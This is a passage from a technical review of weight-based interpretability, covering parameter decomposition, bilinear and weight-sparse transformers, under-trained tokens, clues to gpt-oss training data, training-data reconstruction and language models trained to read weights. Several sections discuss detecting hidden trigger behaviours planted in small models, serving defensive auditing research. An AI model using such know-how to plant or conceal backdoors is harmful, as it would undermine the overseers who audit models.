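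For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs, which are small corrections to the same matrix, to do the same thing as the manual edit. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the surrounding text but more across the whole dataset. A LoRA trained on 947 examples caused less in both. The training examples came from places where the VPD subcomponent was important, so the LoRA baseline also depended on the decomposition. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents.

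### What the dataset never triggers

VPD decomposes a network's weights, but it uses a great deal of data to do so. The only property of the decomposition that doesn't depend on data is that the parts add up to the weights. Training compares outputs on text from the Pile, so that text determines how the weights are divided into subcomponents. The network that predicts causal importance takes the model's activations as input. To label each subcomponent, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 passages in which that subcomponent was important, along with statistics about the tokens.

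In the toy network with Paris and Quito, neuron B links Quito to Ecuador, but the corpus never mentions Quito. B's weights still have to be somewhere in the sum, but removing them never changes an output on this corpus, so nothing gives them any importance. They could end up in Δ, in a subcomponent that is never alive, or spread over several of these. The same is true of neuron C, which no input can activate. A list of live subcomponents would include A and leave out B and C, just like a list made from activations.

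Even the entry for A could be wrong. A's key is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the second coordinate stands for Quito. Suppose that one subcomponent gives A the key (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and another gives it (0, −1, 0, 0, 0). They add up to the right key, and since the second coordinate is always zero on this corpus, only the first subcomponent has any effect. This decomposition would score the same as the correct one on VPD's training objective. If "Quito" later appears, the whole network still works because the two subcomponents cancel on that coordinate. But someone reading the first subcomponent on its own would conclude that the model associates Quito with France.

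Training might not arrive at such an awkward solution, and a collection as large as the Pile probably leaves few directions completely unused. Rare mechanisms are a more realistic problem. VPD's training used about 13 billion tokens. A mechanism that matters for one in 10 million tokens would have been active about 1,300 times, but its average importance would be one in 10 million, too low to count as alive. A hidden trigger word, like the one Goworek and colleagues trained into a small model, might never appear in the data.

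This question remains open despite the good results without Δ. Removing Δ raises the loss by only 0.01, but that loss was measured on text like the training text. Δ could still contain weights that matter only on other text. Such weights could also be among the 28,940 subcomponents that are not alive, which remain switched on in that test.

Bushnaq and colleagues criticise activation-based methods for making it hard to predict how a network will behave on kinds of text that weren't studied. Their measurements for this model use text from the Pile. They propose running VPD on a narrow subset of data to save money, and say this would recover only the subcomponents relevant to that subset. The same reasoning applies to the Pile, which is a subset of all the text a model could receive.

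Covering more text would require more computation, and the method already uses a lot. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The researchers say that larger models will probably need a larger network to predict importance, and they list both this network and the search for damaging removals as parts to improve before scaling up.

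The leftover and the unused subcomponents are still ordinary weights, so researchers could project them onto the vocabulary without any input text. In the toy network, this could reveal the link from Quito to Ecuador, but it would also show neuron C's "France".

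## Networks designed to have readable weights

All the methods covered so far start from a network trained for performance alone. Researchers can also design a network so that its weights are easier to read. One design changes the non-linear function in the feed-forward layers, and another forces most of the weights to be zero.

The usual non-linear function makes weights hard to read because it switches neurons on and off. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the keys (1, 0) and (1, −2), and each adds its activation to the score of "France". On the input (2, 0), both neurons are on, and raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the score by 2. On the input (2, 3), the second neuron is off, and the same change raises the score by only 1. For any fixed set of active neurons, the layer acts as a single matrix, which one could compute and read. But a large layer has a huge number of such sets, and one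 can't tell from the weights alone which of them occur. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the non-linear function as the reason interpretability researchers had long treated feed-forward layers as irreducible.

### Replacing the switch with a multiplication

If a plain neuron simply lost its non-linear function, the keys and values of its layer would merge into one matrix, and the layer could do no more than that matrix. A gated neuron computes σ(g·x) × (k·x), so it can lose σ and still be non-linear:

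s = (g·x) × (k·x)

A layer of such neurons is called bilinear. If the rows of W are the vectors *g* and the rows of V are the vectors *k*, the layer's activations are (Wx)⊙(Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that these layers would be easier to interpret. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) introduced ways to read them.

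Multiplying out the brackets gives s = xᵀ(gkᵀ)x, a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. To find the layer's effect on one output, such as the score of a token with the unembedding vector *u*, multiply each neuron's matrix gkᵀ by v·u, which is how much its value favours that output, and add up the results:

score = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ (v·u) gkᵀ

Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the average of the two matching entries in Q matters, so Q can be made symmetric without changing any output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the score becomes

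score = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for "not", the second stands for "bad", and the output is the score of "good". The layer has one neuron with g = (1, 0), k = (0, 1) and v·u = 1, so its activation is x₁x₂. The symmetric matrix Q has 0 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5.

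| Input | First term | Second term | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "not" alone | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1), "bad" alone | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1), both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron works as an AND gate for "not bad". Because of the squaring, reversing an input never changes the score, as the last row shows, although adding biases to the layer can correct this. The effect of "not" still depends on whether "bad" is present, as it would in a ReLU layer, but one fixed matrix describes that dependence exactly for every input.

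### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with a single bilinear layer to classify MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They computed the eigenvectors for each class from the weights and drew them as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. For trousers, the top eigenvector detects the gap between the legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per class were sizeable, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, probably partly because all the networks use the same pixels as coordinates.

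These readings also exposed a fault in networks trained without added noise. Some of their eigenvectors gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, where fewer than 1% of the digits have any ink. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors, without running the network, to build masks that cover only these pixels. Adding one of these masks to an image of a digit made the network misclassify it far more often than adding a random mask did. Someone who studied the network's activations on ordinary digits would have had little reason to look at those pixels. But the clearest eigenvectors came from networks trained on images with added noise, so how readable the weights are depends on training as well as architecture.

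Language models are harder, because the useful choices of *u* are not obvious. In a one-layer classifier they are the classes, but a middle layer of a transformer writes mostly for later layers. Pearce and colleagues therefore took their output directions from SAEs, which they had trained on activations. (Another decomposition finds the main output directions from the weights alone, but they demonstrated it only on MNIST.)

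In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, the researchers found a real version of the "not bad" circuit, which they say they cherry-picked. One SAE feature activates when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features for negative words, and it promotes words like "good" and "safe". The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which partly cancel unless both kinds of input are present, as in the example. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

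They also tested many other features in this model and in two larger ones, with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the feature was active. But in one layer of the largest model, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction of the activations improved only slightly. Since the model's weights were the same, much of the features' apparent simplicity depends on which output directions the SAE supplies.

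Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly. With the same amount of training data, a 30-million-parameter bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated design in most current models. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With the same training time, the losses were almost equal because the bilinear layers ran faster. But only the feed-forward layers become easier to read. The attention patterns and the scale factors in normalisation still depend on the input, and two bilinear layers in a row already produce products of four input coordinates.

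### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) train transformers whose weights are mostly zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix, including the token embeddings, and set the rest to zero. The permitted share of nonzero entries starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also keep only about the largest quarter of the activations at each step of the computation.

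Training a transformer to have mostly zero weights removes the interference that fills the connection tables of ordinary models, since a connection with a weight of zero has no effect. It also makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream meaningful. An ordinary transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, as long as the weights are rotated to match, but in a weight-sparse model this would destroy the zeros. For example, rotating the weight vector (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has no zeros. Because each neuron can read only a few coordinates, the training discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

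The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head) that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size in sparse models as in dense models with the same loss on the training data.

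The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Because this number is small, Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the circuit from the weights without data from the task. They are much less hopeful about their circuit for nested lists, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

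Understanding the circuit for nested lists let researchers predict one of the model's errors. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

However, these circuits may not always show what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model for two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 units for the nonsense task of continuing sentences about women with "when" and sentences about men with "is".

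In another test, the sentences had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, where the second rule fails, so it mostly used the first rule. But the search often returned a circuit that used the second. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori switched units off completely instead of holding them at their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful to the model.

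Sparse weights can also produce false entries. Gao and colleagues report that their training leaves many dead neurons. They also require every neuron to have at least four nonzero weights, and they suspect this keeps some irrelevant neurons alive. Like neuron C in the toy network, such neurons have connections that someone could read and list, even though they contribute nothing to the model.

The main drawback is that sparse models are less capable. For a model of a given total size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and can't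 skip zeros scattered through them. Gao and colleagues have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

### Describing single weights

If so few weights are left, perhaps each one has a purpose that fits into a sentence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on feed-forward weights from a sparse model by Gao and colleagues and from one of Drori's, as well as on two dense models. Their method uses data at every stage:

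1. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a text collection, and find the tokens where its predictions change most.
2. They show these passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a short Python function that looks at a token and its neighbours and returns true or false, for example true if the token is "import" or "from".
3. They restore the weight only where the function is true, then only where it is false, and measure how much of the damage each repairs.

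Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on tokens where its description applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, that undoes 90% of the increase. If restoring it only on all other tokens cuts the increase to 0.0008, that undoes 20%. A description passes if the first percentage is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens. This example meets both percentage thresholds. Without the limit on tokens, the description "any token" would pass, because restoring the weight on every token undoes the whole increase.

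The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed. To pass in the last column, a description needed a reliably high average score over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Drori, dense | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
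| Pythia 70M, dense | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a share of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35%, in line with the results on new text. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the four models studied stayed in the same order. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

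Weights can show distinctions that aren't apparent from activations. For example, one neuron in the coding model is active mostly on numbers, so a description of its activations would be something like "digits". But its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

But a description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. The functions also can't express much beyond nearby tokens. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could go back up to eight tokens. So some weights without a passing description may have a clear role that this kind of function can't capture.

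### Reaching existing models

Both designs need a model trained in a special way, so neither can directly reveal what is in the weights of an existing model such as Llama 3. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome this limitation.

Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers. SwiGLU layers like TinyLlama's use the non-linear function z × sigmoid(βz), with β = 1 in most models. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always one half, so the layer is bilinear. The researchers lowered β gradually to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than after the same training with β unchanged. They measured only the loss, so it isn't clear whether the converted layers are as readable as layers that were bilinear from the start. The further training may also have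 changed what the model knows, so reading its weights might not show what the original model knew.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the model as it is and approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few coordinates and writes a few others. They did this for one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in GPT-2 small. The combined errors gave that model a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but its circuits failed on two of their four tasks, so it may have been a weak example of sparse training.

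One version of the method computes A and B without data. When A and B had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version's error was 37% of the matrix's size, compared with 42% for the version that uses data. But the model's predictions were worse with the data-free version, because data shows which errors matter on real text. Yan and colleagues still used text to select the units for each task and to label them.

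The main result is that circuits need fewer connections than with transcoders or VPD, which is a weaker result than showing that a person can read the units. In the one circuit with reported labels, four of six units seemed to concern numbers or measurements, which fit the task of comparing numbers. The units also write to individual coordinates of an ordinary residual stream. Those coordinates are arbitrary, so a short list of them isn't necessarily a short list of concepts.

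Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", which are small translators between the two residual streams, placed before every attention and feed-forward layer. They train the bridges together with the sparse model, aiming for a run to start in one model and finish in the other with the dense model's predictions. In tests on four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

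Training a sparse model to match a frontier model on all its training text would take too much compute. One proposal is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. Researchers might then use its weights to explain how the larger model handles those tasks, but the weights would contain little of the larger model's other knowledge.

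## What inspection of weights has revealed about trained models

Companies don't design the models they release to have readable weights, so people who inspect those models have mostly used crude measurements, such as the length of a vector or the difference between two versions of a model. These have revealed tokens that hardly appeared in a model's training data, and clues to what text that data contained.

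### Tokens with almost no training

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection but rare in the model's training data gets its own token, which then receives almost no training. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's tokenizer, which several later models reuse. Such tokens can make a model invent things or produce garbled text.

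Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens using the length of their input embeddings. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training receives no gradient. Only weight decay changes it, shrinking it slightly at every training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay setting of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps it has about 5% of its original length. The tokens with the shortest embeddings are therefore the most likely to have been absent from training.

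Length is a worse guide in the output matrix, because every row of that matrix takes part in every prediction. At each step, training lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next, and this pushes all the tokens that never come next in much the same direction. For tied models, Land and Bartolo take the average output vector *u* of some tokens they know to be unused, and compute for every other token *t*

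distance = 1 − cos(e_t, u)

where e_t is the token's output vector. A small distance suggests an under-trained token.

Both rankings are data-free, except that the second requires knowing a few unused tokens. Land and Bartolo checked them on the open model OLMo v1.7 7B, because they could get counts of how often each token appeared in its training text. The rankings followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. The researchers also ran the model on prompts that should make it repeat a given token, and counted the token as under-trained if its probability always stayed below 1%. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 met this condition. The 993 tokens that looked most suspicious from the weights included 175 of those 191. The other 818 passed the test, though Land and Bartolo think that some tokens that pass can still cause trouble.

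When repeated on about two dozen models, the procedure typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. The number depends heavily on how well the tokenizer fits the training data. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer comes from the same text collection as its training data, had 14 confirmed tokens, while Llama 3 8B had 556.

Interpreting the length of a token's embedding requires knowing how the model was trained. An early version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the embeddings of unused tokens never shrank. In Pythia, weight decay applied only to weights used in a training step, so the embeddings of unused tokens kept lengths well above zero, though they were still shorter than others.

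### Clues to the training data of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss* model card describes the training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text. According to the card, the tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a blog post from September 2025, examines the lengths of the model's input embeddings. About 936 tokens have a length of around 2. They are mostly reserved tokens and bytes that don't occur in valid text, so they probably never appeared in training. The longest embeddings have lengths over 200, and the English words among them include "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover". The blogger suggests that training may have ended with reinforcement learning on code, or that words used in reasoning may receive unusually large updates. The lengths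 don't favour either explanation.

Among tokens in other languages, many of the longest embeddings belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. The blogger asked models in the gpt-oss and GPT-5 families to translate the 50 longest Chinese tokens, to test whether these phrases had occurred in training. A model receives each token as a single number, without its characters, so if it translates a token correctly, that token was probably in its training data. The models translated some of the tokens and repeatedly failed on others. The blogger concludes that the training data of both families included phrases from adult websites.

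The candidates for this test came from the weights, but the evidence comes from running the models. GPT-5's weights aren't public, so the blogger could test it only because it shares its vocabulary with gpt-oss. The models also did better on tokens with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a correlation of 0.45. This is weak evidence that some of the text came from GitHub, because phrases common there may be common across the web.

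One reader objected that an embedding's length reflects many things at once, and pointed out that short embeddings indicate unused tokens only if gpt-oss has separate input and output matrices. The second point can be answered with a number from a later analysis of the output matrix.

### Singular directions of the output matrix

That analysis comes from Miyashita (2026). *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies singular value decomposition to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. The method takes five lines of code and uses no input data. The largest singular value for GPT-OSS-120B is 21.76. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, so none of this model's output vectors is longer than 21.76. Some of the input embeddings in the blog post are about ten times that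 long, and the blogger believes they came from the same model. If so, the model's input and output matrices must be separate.

Many of the token lists are easy to interpret. In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for the first direction has punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" at the top, and a later one has programming terms such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". In Qwen, the lists for several directions consist of Korean characters. Gemma has one direction for plural French adjectives and one for adverbs such as "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably".

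The most surprising directions in Gemma correspond to lists of words with the long s (ſ), a letter that English printers stopped using around 1800, as in "Houſe" and "itſelf". Miyashita measures a list's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the output vectors of its 20 tokens. The long-s lists score 0.88, the highest value in the study. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contained enough digitised historical documents to dominate the output matrix.

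The old spellings may instead have been common in the text used for the tokenizer but rare in the text used for the model. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with the long s among the under-trained tokens of the first generation of Gemma, whose vocabulary is the same size. Training pushes the output vectors of under-trained tokens in a common direction, which would also give the long-s tokens high cosine similarities. Comparing them with Gemma's unused tokens would help decide between the two explanations, but Miyashita doesn't report such a comparison.

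The method also shows only half of each direction, because Miyashita lists the tokens at only one end. SVD leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, since reversing both of its singular vectors gives the same matrix.

Some of the paper's claims go far beyond the token lists. Gemma's singular values fall in steps, from 410 to a group between 107 and 74, then to another between 61 and 44. Miyashita suggests that Google may have trained the model to have this structure to make its output easier to control, but calls the idea "purely speculative". The paper also reports offensive vocabulary in several of Qwen's directions but doesn't print the words. Other researchers could check this because Qwen's weights are public.

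Comparing Gemma and Qwen before and after instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) gives firmer results. Miyashita couldn't make this comparison for GPT-OSS-120B because only the tuned version is public. In Gemma, the token lists stayed the same and no similarity score changed by more than 0.003, so the tuning must have worked through other matrices. In Qwen, some directions whose top tokens had been brackets and punctuation had Turkish, Korean and English words at the top after tuning.

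Miyashita also uses the decomposition to look for faulty tokens. If S_k is the size of direction *k* and U_tk is token *t*'s entry in it, the score is

score(t) = S₁|U_t1| + S₂|U_t2| + …

Each term in the score is the absolute value of one coordinate of the token's output vector after a rotation. For example, a vector with rotated coordinates (3, −4) has a score of 7 and a length of 5. The score is therefore related to the vector's length, and it flags tokens whose output vectors are unusually short.

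In GPT-OSS-120B, 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, scored more than two standard deviations below the average of 9.95. They include a Chinese token that users already knew to be faulty. That token was in a group scoring about 0.87, close to the minimum of 0.63, which is stronger evidence that low scores indicate faulty tokens than its presence among the 9,819 alone. Miyashita hasn't measured what share of the flagged tokens are faulty.

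The same low-scoring group contains Chinese phrases about lotteries. The blogger found phrases like these among the longest input embeddings in gpt-oss, and the models couldn't translate many of them. Land and Bartolo pick their candidates in untied models by searching for short input embeddings, which would have missed these phrases. The blogger expected these embeddings to be short and couldn't explain why they weren't.

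### From weights back to training examples

For small image classifiers, researchers have recovered actual training pictures. Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, start from a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. If gradient descent continues until such a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the weights θ settle, apart from their overall size, into the form

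θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂, … are the training images, and each *y* is 1 or −1, depending on the class. ∇Φ(x) lists how much the network's output for *x* would change with each weight. The numbers λ are never negative, and they are positive only for images nearest the boundary between the classes, so the weights are a sum of contributions from those images.

To recover the images, the researchers start with random candidate images and random λ, compute the right-hand side of the equation, and adjust the images and λ until the result matches the weights. They don't need to know the number of training images, as long as they start with more than twice as many candidates. The search uses no real images, but it runs the network on the candidates, so it isn't strictly data-free.

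A match doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed images are the training images. In the simplest classifier, Φ(x) = θ·x, the list ∇Φ(x) is *x*. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5). The training set could have been (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −1) in the negative class, since with both λ at 0.25 the sum is (0.5, 0.5). But (2, 0) and (0, −2) give the same sum, and both sets also meet the theorem's other conditions. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), which re-examines these reconstructions, defines the sets of inputs that fit a network in this sense. The true training set is always one of them, but others can fit too. A large network imposes many more equations than this example, which leaves less freedom in choosing the inputs.

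*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the method has recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect images, but all such attacks work only for simple networks trained on a few thousand examples at most. The theorem also excludes networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A transformer's residual stream consists of such connections, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

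Text raises a further problem, because no one can adjust a word slightly in the way one adjusts a pixel. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore select existing text instead of generating it. They assume that someone has the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, and wants data that would have a similar effect to the unknown fine-tuning data. Their method, SELECT, has four steps:

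1. It takes passages from a public collection and, for classification tasks, has the fine-tuned model label them.
2. For each passage, it computes how training on that passage would change the model's last layer.
3. It compresses each of these changes to 4,096 numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
4. It picks passages one at a time so that their combined change points from the old weights towards the new ones.

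Picking passages by how well each one matches on its own fails, because the best matches tend to resemble one another. On one task, this method had 48% accuracy, compared with 66% for random choice.

The table shows how well the original model performed after training on 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT, on 1,000 random ones, or on the true data. The first three rows give accuracy for GPT-2 medium. The last two give perplexity, where lower is better.

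| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| General text, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| General text, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The difference between two sets of weights clearly contains usable information about the fine-tuning data, but some of the improvement comes simply from choosing passages that are easy to predict. A baseline that chose the easiest passages without using the weight difference gave a perplexity of 2.63 for the 1B model, almost the same as SELECT. For the 3B model, the same baseline reached 2.76, and SELECT did better.

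The selected passages are substitutes that hardly resemble the original training data. On a measure of distance between collections of text, the selected passages for the news task scored 1.07, random passages 1.11, and a sample of the true data 0.685. For the Llama models, the selected and random passages were almost equally far from the true data. When the researchers mixed true data into the public collection, SELECT did better as the share of true data grew. The result also depends on the text available to choose from. On the encyclopedia task, selecting from a collection of film reviews gave an accuracy of 11%, while selecting from encyclopedia text gave 60%. SELECT therefore uses a great deal of data, and its output concerns what a model was trained on rather than what it learned.

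### Language models trained to read weights

In these studies a person decides what to measure. Another approach is to train a language model to interpret the weights. Goel and colleagues (2025) do this for changes to a model, using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. According to *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), the method trains models to report in plain language how fine-tuning has changed their own weights. It requires the model from before fine-tuning as a reference.

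Kabra and colleagues want a reader that can examine any network without a reference. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read transformers with one layer and about 2,000 parameters. They fed each row of a weight matrix to the language model as if it were a token, with a label for its matrix. They used new networks throughout training, so the reader couldn't memorise them.

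The first task was simulation, or predicting the small network's output on a given input. When the researchers asked for a whole feed-forward layer at once, accuracy stopped improving at 45%. A classifier that used only the layer's input reached 45.1%, so the reader had probably learned to ignore the weights. The researchers then split the calculation into five steps, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code for the operations between them. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

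This figure is easy to overrate, because an ordinary program computes the same outputs exactly, and simulating a network on a chosen input is a way of running it. The experiment does show that a language model can learn to multiply weights it receives as input, and that the difficulty was in combining the steps.

The second task comes closer to reading without inputs. The researchers trained the reader to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", about networks with harmless defects. They then tested it on 50 normal networks and 50 with a planted hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain token does. The reader had not seen any networks with hidden behaviours in training. The researchers combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one suspicion score per network.

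The usual measure for such a score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two tampered networks score 9 and 4 and two normal ones score 5 and 1, the tampered network scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

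The reader scored 0.93 on the standard kind of hidden behaviour and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, some meant to be hard to detect. In the mixed test, a simple statistic based on the attention weights did slightly better than the reader on the standard kind (0.927 against 0.889). The reader's advantage is that it rarely fails completely. On two of the other kinds it scored 0.74 and 0.77, while the statistic was no better than guessing.

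At the setting where the weight reader caught 94% of networks with the standard kind of tampering, it also flagged 20% of normal networks. If an auditor checked 10,000 networks, 100 of which had this kind of tampering, the weight reader would flag 94 of those and 1,980 normal ones, so only about one in 22 flagged networks would have been tampered with.

A flag also reveals very little, because the reader doesn't receive the token embeddings and so can't name the token that sets off the behaviour. Its questions are about features such as the size of the attention weights, and Kabra and colleagues say that it detects statistical signs of tampering rather than the mechanism. Starting from the reader that had learned to simulate networks lowered the score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73, so learning to compute with weights mostly didn't help. The researchers also haven't tested whether a smaller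 detector, without a language model, would do as well. Feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million, and Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, about 4 million times as many as these networks.

General models without such training also seem to be best at reading traces of the training process. In Ahmed's November 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that one image classifier had stopped after about three training updates. The classifier stored averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, and many were close to 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. Claude also inferred that networks trained on Japanese characters had seen only grey images, although the prompt described the input as colour. It reasoned that the three colour channels of a grey image are identical and always receive identical updates, so training can't make their weights diverge.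 The conclusion was right, but the evidence was weaker than it seemed, because two networks trained on colour photographs passed the same check. Claude then wrongly identified the data set as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 80–85% confidence.

Claude also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Correctly naming a famous data set is therefore poor evidence that a model has read the weights. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, so they can't show how often such errors occur.

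These inspections found traces of the training data, changes between versions and anomalies, but no facts of the form "Dublin is the capital of Ireland". A plausible reason is that each fact shares its weights with many others, so a single statistic is unlikely to pick it out. Such a statistic can detect undertraining because it shortens or turns a token's whole vector, and fine-tuning because it moves many weights together.

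## What activation-based lists leave out

Inspecting weights has revealed few facts so far, but a general argument suggests that weights should still give the more complete inventory:

1. A network's weights fix everything it has learned.
2. An activation-based method can list only what its inputs trigger.
3. A weight-based method can list what the network stores, whatever the inputs.

Premise 1 is hardly disputed, and premise 2 is true almost by definition. But premise 2 doesn't establish how much is left out, or whether a lack of inputs is the main cause.

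Knowledge can be missing from an activation-based list for three reasons. Researchers may not have tried an input that triggers it. If they did, the dictionary they use to describe activations may have no entry for it, or the entry may have the wrong description. Working without inputs would solve only the first problem.

### Inputs that nobody tried

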